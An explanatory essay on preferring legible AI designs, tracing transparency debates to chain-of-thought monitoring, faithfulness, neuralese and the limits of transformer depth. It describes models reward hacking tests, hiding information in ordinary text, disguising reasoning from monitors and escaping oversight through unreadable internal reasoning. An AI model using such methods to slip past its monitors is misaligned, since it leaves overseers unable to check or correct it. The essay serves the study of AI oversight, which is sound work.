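# Choosing AI architectures for legibility: the case of chain-of-thought reasoning

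## What does it mean to choose an AI architecture for its legibility?

The architecture of an AI system is its basic computational design: its parts, how information passes between them, and in what form. Developers usually choose an architecture for its capabilities and running costs, but they can also choose it for its legibility, the degree to which a reader can understand the text or internal states in which the system reasons. Choosing for legibility means preferring, among the designs that could do a job, one whose reasoning people can follow and check. Writers on AI risk compared possible routes to advanced AI this way well before today's language models existed. The comparison resurfaced after September 2024, when OpenAI released a model that worked through hard problems in written text before it answered.

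Suppose a company asks two equally capable AI systems to repair a program until it passes a set of automatic tests. One system writes out in sentences what it has found and what it might try, and uses those notes to decide what to do next. The other passes vectors, which are long lists of numbers, from step to step without turning them into words. Both systems return programs that pass the tests with the same cheat, which is to return the expected answers for the five inputs the tests use.

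With either system, an overseer can check a good deal, including the finished code, the commands the system ran and the files it opened. If the system works in sentences, the overseer can also read its notes, which may mention that the tests cover only five inputs. A second program can look for such remarks while the work is still going on. If the system works in vectors, the overseer has an equally complete record, with every number at every step, but no way to translate it into words. In the talk *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, Korbak (2025), a researcher at OpenAI, recalled that ten years earlier people in the field expected agents of this kind and thought they would have to judge them by behaviour alone, without seeing their goals, beliefs or plans.

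The example assumes that the two systems are equally capable. Much of the real dispute is about what to do when the vector system is better or cheaper, and people have argued about that before.

### The older ranking of routes

People have wanted readable programs since at least 1977, when Margaret Boden, a British philosopher of cognitive science, wrote that programs should be "intelligible and explicit" so that humans would stay in control. Luke Muehlhauser quoted her in *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems* (2013), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI.

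MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky had made a stricter demand in his chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008, edited by Bostrom and Cirkovic). He wanted an AI that could rewrite its own code many times and still keep exactly the goal its builders had given it. Two of the field's strongest techniques looked unfit for that. A neural network, a program that learns by adjusting many numerical weights, does not show its user how it reaches its decisions. Evolutionary programming, which varies programs at random and keeps those that score well, produces code that mostly works in the circumstances its makers tested but may also do something else. Yudkowsky's example of sound practice came from chip design. A manufacturer cannot patch a chip with 155 million transistors after selling it, so engineers guide a theorem-proving program through a formal proof that the design is correct, and a simple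 verifier checks each step.

He also retold a story, which he warned might be apocryphal, about why testing is a poor substitute. Researchers working for the US Army trained a neural network on fifty photographs of camouflaged tanks among trees and fifty of trees alone. The network correctly sorted another hundred photographs they had held back, but it did no better than chance in the Pentagon's own tests. The tank photographs came from cloudy days and the others from sunny ones, so the network had learned to recognise the weather. Testing on the held-back photographs could not reveal the mistake because they followed the same pattern, but someone able to read the rule inside the network could have found it.

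*The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom and Yudkowsky, 2011), a draft chapter for a Cambridge handbook, gives a more everyday example. A bank uses a learning algorithm to screen mortgage applications. The algorithm isn't given applicants' race, but the approval rate for black applicants still falls. If the algorithm is a complicated neural network or a product of simulated evolution, it may be nearly impossible to find out why. If it is a decision tree (a branching list of questions) or a Bayesian network (a map of which facts bear on which others, with probabilities attached), an auditor may be able to discover that it uses the addresses of people who were born or used to live in poor areas.

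Muehlhauser's post used such examples to rank systems roughly by legibility, and he presented the ranking as a common view, not a consensus. Logic-based systems ranked highest because people write their rules by hand and each statement has one precise meaning. Decision trees and Bayesian networks came next, with neural networks and evolved programs at the bottom. Engineers could also sometimes prove mathematically that a logic-based program met its specification, but Muehlhauser acknowledged that such proofs cover little. In the CICS project, a well-known industrial case, only about a tenth of the system went through formal treatment. A proof is also only as good as the specifier's guess about what might go wrong.

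His doubts about the ordering have held up better than the ordering. Two hundred logical rules may be easier to follow than a Bayesian network with two hundred nodes, but he did not know whether that would still be true with a hundred thousand of each. A Bayesian network whose nodes match no human concept may be no clearer than a large neural network. And some of a method's apparent transparency may come from a good interface for inspecting it.

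Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, applied the comparison to whole routes to machine intelligence. Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, considered three:

- synthetic AI, which programmers design without copying the brain;
- whole brain emulation, a working digital copy of a particular human brain;
- neuromorphic AI, which borrows some of the brain's organisation without reproducing it closely enough to count as a copy.

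In *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, an article for general readers in The Conversation, he favored a mathematical approach from first principles over a neuromorphic one because it would be more likely to force programmers to understand what they were doing. He compared this to an exam, where a student who works out the answers needs to understand more than one who copies a classmate. He also disliked routes that rely on sheer computing power, because they can succeed while their builders understand too little.

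Brain emulations are hard to rank by transparency. People have long experience of what human minds can and cannot do, so an emulation might be easier to predict than an unfamiliar AI. But Muehlhauser pointed out that an emulation built with the neuroscience of 2013 would be mostly a black box, even though every bit of it would be stored in a computer and searchable. Bostrom added that knowing a person's abilities is not enough to predict how a digital copy will respond once engineers start to enhance it. A designed system could at least be built to stay understandable when it is modified.

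Bostrom also saw a problem with acting on any such ranking. Two technologies can be what he called coupled, meaning that work on one tends to bring about the other. Suppose emulation is the safest route, synthetic AI the next safest and neuromorphic AI the worst. A funder who pays for emulation research also pays for detailed maps of the brain and better models of its circuits, and AI developers may use those to build neuromorphic AI before anyone completes an emulation. The funder would then have helped bring about the worst outcome, when backing synthetic AI might have secured the second best. Even if emulation succeeded, a transition to more powerful synthetic AI would still follow. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading group's summary of the chapter, reports that Bostrom was uncertain about the total risk, because emulation probably lowers the risk of the first transition but adds the risk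 of another. Anyone who now promotes a readable kind of AI faces the same question about what else the work will speed up.

### Why the opaque route won

The rankings had little effect on what people built, and the texts that contain them largely explain why. Muehlhauser quoted Nusser's 2009 work on safety-related machine learning, which found that the methods with the best predictive performance were usually hard to interpret, while the interpretable ones were limited in what they could predict. Muehlhauser advised putting reliability ahead of capability in safety-critical systems, but a company that followed this advice would have had to sell a less capable product.

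Better hardware pushed in the same direction. Yudkowsky's chapter argues that the minimum understanding researchers need to build an AI falls as computers improve. Natural selection is the extreme case, since it produced human intelligence through an enormous amount of trial and error, with no understanding at all. Yudkowsky feared that the mature, powerful and publicly available techniques would all be of the wrong kind, and that building a safe design would mean redoing three decades of work. People close to MIRI expected to face this problem. A participant in Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013) guessed that the easiest and fastest route to general AI was "some massive kluge of machine learning", and thought that someone who cared about safety from the beginning would build something very different.

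By then deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, had won the main image recognition contest of 2012 by a wide margin. Over the following years it took over speech recognition, translation and Go. It resembles the approaches Bostrom liked least, because it takes a loose idea from the brain and makes up for missing theory with data and computing power. No logic-based system came near it on these tasks, so choosing a legible design now meant choosing a system that did not do the job. Researchers who cared about transparency mostly turned to studying networks after training, hoping to work out what the weights represented.

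### Tokens, layers and the forward pass

The language models that followed are neural networks too, and most of them use a design called the transformer, which researchers at Google published in 2017. A transformer handles text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. It turns each token into a vector and sends the vectors up through a stack of layers. In each layer the vector at a given position takes in information from the positions before it, and the layer then transforms the result. If *h*(*t*, *l*) stands for the vector at position *t* after layer *l*, then

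*h*(*t*, *l*) = *f*ₗ( *h*(1, *l*−1), *h*(2, *l*−1), …, *h*(*t*, *l*−1) )

where *f*ₗ is the function that layer *l* learned in training. The vector that leaves the top layer at the latest position fixes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the layers again. One such run, from input to output, is a forward pass, and it produces one token.

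People can read a transformer's input and output tokens, but everything between them is vectors. OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3 has 96 layers and represents each token with 12,288 numbers, so the vectors after each layer alone contain about 1.2 million numbers per token. Nobody designed those numbers to mean anything to a reader. In Muehlhauser's ordering, a transformer belongs at the bottom with the other neural networks.

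A model has a fixed number of layers, which limits how far it can get with a problem in one forward pass. It can get further by writing down its intermediate steps. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) compares this to the notes a person makes while doing hard mathematics. To multiply 47 by 38, a model might first write that 47 times 30 is 1,410, then that 47 times 8 is 376, and finally that the sum is 1,786. Once the model has written 1,410, that number becomes part of its input, and every later forward pass can use it. The text a model writes for itself before its answer or action is called its chain of thought (CoT).

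Chain-of-thought reasoning began as a prompting technique. Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, traces it to a May 2022 paper, after which users learned to get better answers by telling the model to think step by step. On 12 September 2024, OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* announced o1, a model trained with reinforcement learning to do this well. Models trained this way became known as reasoning models. In the usual form of this training, the model makes many attempts at problems with checkable answers, and the training software adjusts the weights to make the kinds of text that led to correct answers more likely. OpenAI reported that o1 ranked in the 89th percentile on competitive programming questions, placed among the top 500 students in the United States in a qualifier for the national mathematics olympiad, and exceeded the accuracy of people with doctorates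 on a set of physics, biology and chemistry questions.

### A choice within deep learning

OpenAI presented o1 as an advance in capability, and the readable text was a by-product. Korbak calls this luck and stresses that it was far from obvious that general-purpose agents would come to reason in natural language. The strongest systems available were neural networks, as opaque inside as before, but they now left a written record of much of their work on hard problems, a combination the older rankings had not allowed for.

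That record gives less than Yudkowsky or Muehlhauser had asked for. They wanted to inspect the mechanism, so as to know before a system ran what goal it would pursue and whether the goal would survive changes to the code. A chain of thought is a product of the mechanism. It gives evidence about one piece of work at a time and proves nothing about the next. But Bostrom and Yudkowsky also pointed out that nobody can check a general AI's behaviour in every situation ahead of time, so overseers have to verify what the system is trying to do. When a model does write down a plan to get round a test, they have direct evidence of that.

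Whether a chain of thought is legible is separate from who gets to read it. OpenAI hid o1's raw chain of thought from users, so only OpenAI had full access to it. A commenter in the forum thread *OpenAI o1* (2024) thought it was a good sign that OpenAI was not training the hidden text to follow its content policy, because the model would then have less incentive to keep deceptive thoughts out of it.

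Developers again have a choice between reasoning in sentences and reasoning in vectors, because text is only one way to get more reasoning out of a network. A developer can also let the model carry out more steps in its vectors before it writes anything, for instance by running the same layers several times for each token. Researchers call this latent reasoning. Neuralese is the informal name for its extreme form, in which the model carries out long trains of thought in vectors that people cannot read. Korbak thinks a shift in the field towards such architectures is probably the most worrying threat to monitoring. In September 2026, a press report that OpenAI had used repeated layers in its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, started a public argument about what had been a worry among researchers. Both options are deep learning and can use much the same data and hardware, so a developer who prefers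 legible reasoning no longer has to give up the methods that work. How much capability the developer gives up by choosing it has to be measured.

### Legibility, faithfulness and monitorability

People who defend written reasoning often call it "transparent", which conflates three properties that don't always occur together. Legibility, as above, is whether a reader can understand the text. Faithfulness is whether the text reflects the computation that produced the answer. Monitorability is how well an observer can predict properties of the model's behaviour, such as misconduct, from what they can see of the model.

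Suppose the bank now screens applications with a reasoning model, which receives each applicant's income, debts and address and writes a chain of thought before it decides. Suppose also that the model rejects some applicants it would have approved with a different address and the same income and debts. An auditor wants to find these rejections.

In the first case, the chain of thought is a paragraph that discusses the applicant's debts and concludes that they are too high. It is legible because anyone can read it, but unfaithful because it leaves out the applicant's address, which decided the outcome. An auditor who sees only the chain of thought cannot tell this rejection from one that was really based on debt, so the model is hard to monitor for this purpose.

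Now suppose training has reduced the text to a private shorthand, in which the meaningless word "vell" appears whenever someone's address counts against them. If the auditor deletes "vell" and lets the model continue from there, the rejection becomes an approval, which is good evidence that the word affects the decision. The text is faithful on this point, though a newcomer couldn't understand it. An auditor who compares a few hundred decisions can still notice the pattern and use it to flag cases, so the model is fairly easy to monitor even though it is barely legible.

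Suppose instead that the text is in plain English and includes the applicant's neighbourhood as a reason against them. It also shows the debt calculation done by the textbook method, although the network computed the figure differently within its layers. The account is partly unfaithful, but this doesn't matter to an auditor who is checking only for the use of addresses. Korbak has cases like this in mind when he grants that chains of thought are not always faithful but argues that they may be faithful enough for the purposes that matter.

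Each property also needs its own test. To measure legibility, a researcher can ask readers to explain a passage and check whether they get it right. To measure faithfulness, the researcher has to intervene, for example by changing the address or cutting a word from the text, and see what happens to the answer. To measure monitorability, the researcher gives an observer cases whose true outcome is known and counts how many the observer gets right. The score applies only to that observer and that kind of misconduct, and the observer can use evidence besides the text. If the model looks up house prices in the applicant's street before each rejection, the auditor has a clue even when the written reasoning discusses only debt.

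Architecture most directly affects whether the steps between question and answer pass through words or stay in vectors. Training and task difficulty also affect how much of the reasoning is written out. A model that runs its layers several times per token can still write fluent English while doing more of its reasoning before each word, and someone who reads only the English may see no difference.

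## Who argued that AI should reason in language, and on what grounds?

The main arguments for readable reasoning predate reasoning models. In 2022 and 2023, when chain-of-thought reasoning was still a prompting technique, a few researchers thought it might help people supervise much more capable systems. In most of their proposals, they argued that people have a better chance of overseeing a system that reasons in words than one whose reasoning they cannot read, without claiming that reasoning in words makes a system safe.

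### Checking the steps instead of the result

Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun wrote *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022) to explain the strategy of Ought, a research organisation that was building an AI research assistant. They contrasted outcome-based training, which adjusts the whole system at once to improve its final results, with process-based training, in which people break the task into steps that make sense on their own and supervise each one. If a user asks whether iron supplements would help them, a process-based assistant might search for studies, check whether each was a randomised trial on people like the user, and summarise those that were. The user can trust the answer because the steps are sound, even if nobody has data on how earlier answers turned out.

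Stuhlmüller and Byun saw two problems with training AI systems on outcomes. For some questions, such as the effects of a policy over decades, nobody can collect enough outcomes to train on. Where outcomes are measurable, tampering with the measurement may eventually be easier for a capable enough system than doing the job. One of their headings is "safety by construction", but under it they claim only that people who understood the role of every component might be able to avoid this kind of failure. They added that outcome-based designs are hard to abandon once established, and concluded that researchers should develop process-based methods before they urgently need them.

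Each step would still run on a neural network, and Stuhlmüller and Byun conceded that training shapes every layer of a network by results. They proposed keeping the opaque pieces small, with little computation and little unreadable memory in each, so that not much could be hidden in any one of them. They worried more about competition, because a developer can almost always improve a system's score on a given measure by training all its parts together, and the parts then lose their separate meanings. That had already happened in image recognition and language processing. They hoped that a process-based system might reject changes that blurred a component's role, but a commenter doubted that anyone running such a system would add this rule if the results would be better without it.

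Tamera Lanham applied a similar idea to the text a single model writes. The post *Externalized reasoning oversight* (August 2022) proposed making a language model think out loud and overseeing it through that reasoning. If the written reasoning produces the answer, an overseer who reads it can check the cause of the model's behaviour and find a plan to deceive people before the model carries it out, which checking outputs alone cannot do. Lanham called the property this requires authenticity, which roughly means that the reasoning is complete, has no meaning hidden in its wording and is causally responsible for the answer.

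Lanham also suggested encouraging models to reason in text by giving them fewer layers. Such a model can do less in one forward pass, so it should depend more on what it writes, though Lanham accepted that it would have to remain reasonably competitive to be useful. *Architectures for Increased Externalisation of Reasoning* later proposed research on designs that move more of the reasoning into text, to reduce the risk that neuralese replaces it.

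Readers of Lanham's post raised several objections:

- People rationalise even in their private thoughts, so a model might too. Lanham replied that tests should reveal reasoning that does not cause the conclusion, for example by corrupting part of the text to see whether the answer changes.
- Many decisions are easier to make than to explain, so a model that has to explain itself will lose to one that doesn't. Another reader answered that mathematics and programming suffer little from this and might be enough for AI to transform the economy. OpenAI's o1 reported some of its best results in those two fields two years later.
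- An AI could destroy people as a side effect of some large project without ever considering them, which would leave no incriminating sentence to find. Lanham accepted this limit, since the proposal was meant to catch only reasoning that overseers would disapprove of.

In July 2023 Lanham posted a summary of two papers from the AI developer Anthropic that tested authenticity. According to Anthropic's *Measuring and Improving the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, whether models ignored the reasoning they had written depended on the task and the size of the model. A developer therefore cannot assume that a model's reasoning is authentic just because the model writes out its steps.

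### Accepting a slower route

Conjecture, an AI company in London, was willing to give up more capability than the others. Its *Cognitive Emulation* (2023) uses "Magic" to mean computation that works without anyone knowing how. The paper argues that developers get most new capabilities by adding Magic, so they cannot predict what a system will be able to do or tell when it becomes dangerous. It also argues that laws and institutions assume actors with roughly human abilities, and that people have long experience with such actors. Conjecture concluded that developers should build systems from parts they understand, and that these systems should reason as people do and keep their abilities within the human range. Such a system would be good at chess "for the same reasons humans are good at chess".

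Conjecture ranked this design above both current deep learning and the brain emulations that earlier writers had discussed. An emulated brain is still a black box, even if people trust it because they trust the copying process. Conjecture wanted the finished system itself to be understandable. It didn't insist on language or any other particular technique, as long as the builders kept track of every opaque part they used. On another page, Conjecture advises building AI by component, "using LLMs [large language models] sparingly". Ought and Lanham, by contrast, hoped to get readable reasoning out of language models.

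Conjecture admitted that this would be a slower way to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do almost any intellectual work a person can. It compared the approach to Deep Blue, a chess program that took a great deal of specialised human work and was still far weaker than AlphaZero, which is in some ways simpler.

On the forum LessWrong, one reader of *Cognitive Emulation* said it sounded like a wish, not a research agenda. Another thought such a system would be harder to build than any AGI, and noted that people had tried something similar before deep learning without success. A third pointed out that dividing a system into components does not by itself make it interpretable, and that someone would have to show that a particular design was. Conjecture had said it would share few technical details while others were racing to build powerful AI, so readers had no design to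 examine.

Some readers defended the attempt. One recalled that a rival project to sequence the human genome started about seven years after the original, used a different technology, and finished at about the same time. Unlike that project, Conjecture had not yet shown a technology that worked.

### A forecast that AI would think in English

Roger (2023), in *The Translucent Thoughts Hypotheses and Their Implications*, asked what would follow if AI came to reason in English because that worked best, whether or not anyone chose it for safety. Fabien Roger's forecast has three parts:

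1. The first AGIs will have large language models at their core.
2. A model will not be able to find an effective plan to defeat humanity within a single forward pass.
3. Models will solve complex tasks by writing English text.

Roger called this combination likely, but gave it only about a 20% chance if AGI arrives before 2030. He thought text was the only reasonably efficient material from which a network could learn to reason and plan. He supported the claim about forward passes by comparing models with people. A person needs minutes to devise a complex deception, which means more than 100,000 sequential steps at about a millisecond per neuron firing. He expected the models in the first AGIs to have fewer than 2,000 layers. He also argued that a model trained on human writing can use written steps with little extra training, whereas it would have to learn new mechanisms from very sparse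 rewards to reason in some internal code.

Roger listed ways his forecast could be wrong. A new architecture might allow many more steps in each pass. An AI that was extremely good at hacking might succeed by following a simple rule of thumb, with no long plan for anyone to read. Reinforcement learning with enough computing power might produce a private language that works better than English. Reasoning models have so far matched his forecast about English text, but developers trained them with large amounts of reinforcement learning, which he had thought might make it wrong.

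Roger also said that such systems "are not safe by default". A model can hide information in ordinary-looking text, a practice called steganography. Training that rewards accurate answers might encourage this, since hidden notes let the model work through more steps without lengthening its visible answer. Roger proposed research on detecting and disrupting steganography, and on oversight systems that could summarise exchanges among thousands of copies of a model while missing very little.

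Even so, he ranked these systems above black-box systems optimised with reinforcement learning, which he considered the most likely alternative and much harder to supervise. He suggested moving some of the money and talent going into larger transformers towards networks of cooperating language models. Success would also make AI more capable, so Bostrom's worry about coupled technologies applies here.

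### Agents with written goals

Two philosophers, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2023), made the most optimistic version of the argument in *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe*. A language agent is a program that repeatedly calls a language model to plan and act, and stores its goals in readable text. If a user asks it to book a cheap train ticket, the agent keeps that request in a file, along with the trains it has found and its plan for choosing one. Someone who reads the file can predict the agent's next action from its goals and beliefs, much as they would predict a person's behaviour.

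Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini assume that the risk of losing control of an AGI is proportional to the difficulty of aligning it, which means getting it to pursue the goals people intend. They argue that language agents ease three parts of that problem. First, the user writes the goal in words in a text file, instead of expressing it as a numerical reward that may leave something out. Second, the agent takes its goal from that file, which reduces the danger that training will instil a similar but wrong one. Third, people can read the file, but they can't read the inside of a network. They conclude that the rise of language agents should lower estimates of the risk by roughly a factor of ten.

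One critic imagined an agent that does the opposite of every instruction in its file, which would make the file misleading. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini replied that an agent's design determines how it uses its text, so someone who knows the design can interpret the file fairly easily. That answer works better for the surrounding program than for the language model it calls. A reader of their forum version noted that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano had worried about attacks on the underlying model in a similar scheme, and that his solutions had significant drawbacks. The reader had found no similar discussion for language agents. This omission matters more now that developers use reinforcement learning to train models to get results, because a model may pick up tendencies that appear nowhere in the agent's file.

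Another philosopher, Yum, objected in 2024 that aligned systems would be easier for malicious people to use, so this strategy might do more harm than good. Kirk-Giannini answered that the original claim was only about catastrophes in which people lose control of an AGI. This defence is fair, but it makes the claim narrower than the paper's title.

### The turn to neuralese in *AI 2027*

Reasoning models were in common use by April 2025, when *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, described what might happen if developers gave up readable reasoning. In the story, a company called OpenBrain adopts "neuralese recurrence" in March 2027, which feeds a model's internal vectors back into it without first turning them into words. Its later models become much harder to oversee. In the less disastrous of the two endings, OpenBrain goes back to models that reason in readable text.

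Scott Alexander, a co-author, explained this plot choice in September 2026 on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. Having to put intermediate results into words limits a model, so developers might get a more capable one by removing that requirement. Overseers could then no longer read the model's plans, which is why he and his co-authors used neuralese as a prelude to AIs that escape monitoring.

According to Alexander, critics said the authors had misled readers by describing a hypothetical technology that let AIs think dangerous thoughts undetected. The criticism was partly fair, because no leading developer had announced such a model, but researchers had already published experimental designs that reasoned in vectors. Alexander returned to the criticism after the news about GPT-6 Astra, but questioned whether its design was the same technology. He also wrote that developers could not yet train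 a model to loop through its layers until it had solved a whole problem, because models learn how to reason largely from human text. Roger had given much the same reason in 2023 for expecting models to keep reasoning in writing.

### The position paper of July 2025

Many of these people backed a joint statement, *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025). Of its 41 authors, 11 worked at Google DeepMind, six at OpenAI, five at Anthropic and six at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Roger and Kokotajlo were among the other authors. Four experts endorsed the paper, including Geoffrey Hinton and Ilya Sutskever, two of the best-known figures in deep learning. The authors gave their own views and did not speak for their employers.

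They claimed that written reasoning gives overseers an unusual chance to notice when a model intends to misbehave. An automated monitor can read the chain of thought along with other relevant information and flag anything suspicious. The developer can then block the action, replace it with a safer one or examine the case more closely.

"Chain of Thought Monitorability" (Korbak et al., 2025) gives two reasons to expect a model's written reasoning to be informative. First, on hard enough tasks a transformer has to write down intermediate results, and by default people can understand what it writes. If the worst harms require long reasoning, a monitor will therefore have something to read. Second, models tend to write out their reasoning even when they don't need to, and in published experiments they have written things like "Let's hack" before cheating. The paper treats this tendency as weaker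 support because a future model might lose or override it, and leaves open how much the success of monitoring so far has depended on it.

The usual training of reasoning models also helps because it does not directly grade the chain of thought, so the model may write things there that training would discourage in an answer. Older models that reasoned only when prompted lacked this advantage, because training pushed all their text towards looking helpful and harmless.

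The paper accepted much of the objection that the model that writes the words is opaque. A model could write out harmless reasoning while doing the incriminating reasoning in its layers, or use familiar words with meanings nobody else knows. But it argued that a monitor doesn't need a complete record to be useful as one safety measure among several.

They described four ways in which developers could lose this opportunity:

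- **More reinforcement learning.** As training relies less on human writing and more on rewards for correct results, models may drift away from readable English.
- **Direct training of the chain of thought.** If developers reward reasoning for being short or inoffensive, for example, it may no longer show how the model reached its decision.
- **Indirect pressure.** The same weights often produce both the reasoning and the answer, so training the answer to please people may change the reasoning too. Developers who use a monitor to find and fix flaws in training may also, over several training runs, favour models whose cheating the monitor misses.
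- **New architectures.** Latent reasoning might leave a model with no need to write anything down.

The warning about direct training conflicts with some earlier proposals. Ought wanted people to supervise the reasoning steps, and Lanham had considered training models to reason acceptably. Korbak and colleagues feared that such training could make the text a less faithful record of the model's reasoning, but they also thought it might improve the model's behaviour enough to justify a small loss of monitorability.

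Korbak and colleagues made mild recommendations. They asked developers to create good tests of monitorability, publish the results in the system cards for new models, and consider them when deciding what to train or release. For instance, if monitorability falls during training, a developer might return to an earlier version of the model. A developer considering an architecture without a monitorable chain of thought might ask whether to proceed and, if it releases the model, explain the decision. Korbak and colleagues did not ask anyone to rule out latent reasoning, though some later proposals do. They also made no recommendation on whether to show chains of thought to users. Doing so would let users report problems, but a company might then train the text to look respectable.

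In his talk that November, Korbak said that measuring monitorability and using the results were the two ideas that seemed to have no significant drawbacks. He also said that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had started to discuss monitorability in their system cards.

Korbak and colleagues argued that reasoning in language makes a model easier to oversee, without claiming that it makes the model safe. They warned that when a model can do a task without writing anything down, a harmless-looking chain of thought is not good evidence that the model is behaving well, and that relying on it could create a false sense of safety. Their argument requires only that the text sometimes reveals misconduct a monitor would otherwise miss. It also depends on what other tools overseers have. In 2025, they thought that tools for reading a network's internal states needed further breakthroughs before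 people could rely on them to oversee AI agents. Better tools could change how reasoning in language compares with the alternatives.

They did not expect the advantage to last indefinitely either. Future models might realise that someone is monitoring them and learn to disguise their reasoning, even on hard tasks. For these reasons they recommended monitoring in addition to other safety research, not as a replacement for it. They also warned that a firm commitment to preserve chains of thought in their current form could prevent developers from using a better safety method, such as training a model to reason in safer ways.

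## Why would a model have to write its reasoning down?

The position paper's stronger argument, that hard tasks force a transformer to write things down, follows from how information moves through the model. During a forward pass, information only moves up, from each layer to the next. Only the token that the software picks gets from the top layer back to the bottom. If a calculation needs more dependent steps than the layers can perform, part of it has to go through the text.

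### Why long chains pass through a token

In the formula given earlier, the vector *h*(*t*, *l*) depends on the vectors from layer *l*−1 at position *t* and at the positions before it. Attention, the part of a layer that fetches information from other positions, lets a late token use internal states that the model computed for early ones. Layer 50 at the 200th token can use the output of layer 49 at the 10th, but layer 3 at the 200th token can't, because it receives only the outputs of layer 2. Every step uses up a layer, whichever positions the information passes through, and after *L* layers the information can only influence the choice of the next token.

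That token then enters at the bottom as new input, and the chain continues:

> input → layer 1 → layer 2 → … → layer *L* → written token → layer 1 → … → layer *L* → next written token

If a model with *L* layers answers without writing out its reasoning, its longest chain of sequential computation has about *L* steps. Writing *T* tokens, counting the answer, extends that chain to about *L* × *T* steps. This is why Korbak and colleagues describe the chain of thought as the model's working memory.

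Extra tokens don't help if they carry no information. A model that prints a row of dots does more work in total, because it gets a forward pass for each dot, but the passes run in parallel and none can build on the finished result of another. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, use this to explain why, in an earlier experiment, models that wrote only dots before answering did no better than models that answered at once. Similarly, a model that writes a thousand words of harmless chatter gets a thousand forward passes, but it cannot join them into one long hidden plan unless something in the words carries the plan from one pass to the next.

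### Following a thousand pointers

Suppose a prompt contains a long table of numbered entries, each giving the number of another entry. The model has to start at entry 1, follow 1,000 of these links and output the number of the entry it reaches. It has 100 layers, and each layer can look up one link.

By its last layer, the model has followed 100 links and has 900 left. If it is allowed to write, it can record the number of the entry it has reached and continue from there in the next forward pass. After ten passes it has the answer and has written nine intermediate numbers. A monitor reading the text sees those nine numbers but not the 99 entries between each one and the next.

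A faster method, though, doubles the distance covered in each round. The first round finds, for every entry in the table at once, the entry it points to. Each later round follows the previous round's jumps twice, which reaches two links ahead, then four, then eight, and 1,024 in the eleventh round. *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (2024) proves that a transformer can do something like this for a version of the task in which every link points back to an earlier place in the text. Following *k* links takes ⌊log₂ *k*⌋ + 2 layers, which is 11 for 1,000 links, so the model with 100 layers could in principle solve that version without writing anything.

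So the number of steps a person would take can greatly overstate the number a network needs. The depth argument applies only where no such shortcut exists. One likely example is squaring a number, keeping the remainder after dividing by a fixed large number, and repeating this a thousand times. The doubling trick would require the model to work out the answer for every possible starting number at once, and there are far too many when the numbers are hundreds of digits long. Cryptographers believe that nobody can speed up the repeated squaring much without knowing the prime factors of the divisor.

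### What the theorems prove

Complexity theory asks what a device can compute as its input grows without limit. For a transformer with a fixed number of layers, the answer depends on how much it may write first. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out several cases for an input of *n* tokens:

| Tokens written before the answer | What the transformer can compute |
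|---|---|
| None | Only problems that circuits of a fixed depth can solve (a class called TC⁰) |
| About log *n* | At most slightly more; it still can't tell in general whether a network of one-way streets has a route from A to B |
| In proportion to *n* | Anything a finite-state machine can do |
| A polynomial in *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³ | With all polynomials allowed, exactly the problems an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

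A finite-state machine, such as a turnstile, reads its input one symbol at a time and stores only its current state, which is one of a fixed set. Merrill and Sabharwal found no concrete problem for which a logarithmic number of written steps would help. They also noted that a polynomial number of forward passes through a large model would probably take too much computation to be practical.

The results assume that the model's numerical precision grows no faster than the logarithm of the text's length. Merrill and Sabharwal's proofs of what writing makes possible also use an idealised form of attention, which averages equally over the positions it selects, and a slightly modified version of the usual normalisation step. The claim that a transformer cannot do these things without writing depends on unproved conjectures that most complexity theorists believe, such as the conjecture that TC⁰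 does not contain every problem a finite-state machine can solve.

Li and colleagues held both the precision and the depth of the transformer constant. Without a chain of thought, such a transformer can't tell whether a long string of zeros and ones contains an even number of ones. With *T* written steps, it can imitate any circuit made of *T* logic gates. It computes one gate at a time, writes down the result and reads it back when a later gate needs it. After writing each result, it has its full depth available again for the next gate.

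Li and colleagues also trained small transformers on four tasks. One was to combine a series of shuffles of five objects. Without a chain of thought, the models mostly scored around 20%, no better than guessing. Another was repeated squaring, which a single-layer model could do once it could write out its steps. The squaring test used primes below 1,000, so it did not strictly meet the conditions under which theorists expect the problem to be hard. For comparison, some models were given the same partial results as extra training targets but could not write them down and read them back. On the tasks that are hard to do in parallel, the models that could write still did much better, so the benefit didn't come only from the extra training targets.

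Theorems about inputs of unlimited length limit real models less than they seem to. If the conjectures hold, a transformer with a fixed number of layers will fail on a long enough series of shuffles. But it could combine the shuffles in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and finish a series of 1,000 in ten rounds. A transformer with 100 layers would have enough depth for any series that anyone could write down.

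More recent theory has not changed this. The overview *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) reports that essentially all known results place transformers without a chain of thought inside TC⁰. *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (2024) gives the first proof, without relying on an unproved conjecture, of a limit on multi-layer models, but the proof covers only models that are tiny compared with their input. For a two-layer model whose number of attention heads, width and precision multiply to 2, the input would have to be at least 2²⁵⁶ tokens long for the proof to apply.

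The theorems support the mechanism behind the depth argument, since writing lets a transformer compute more. But we can't tell from them which tasks a particular model can do without writing out its reasoning. They concern whether some setting of the weights would solve every case of a problem, while a model in use has only the weights that training found and may need to solve only an easy case.

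### How much a token can carry

A written token can also carry very little information. If a model picks each token from a vocabulary of 128,000, one token carries at most log₂ 128,000, or about 17 bits. A vector of 8,192 numbers with 16 bits each can hold 8,192 × 16, or about 131,000 bits. A model would need about 7,700 tokens to write out everything one such vector could hold.

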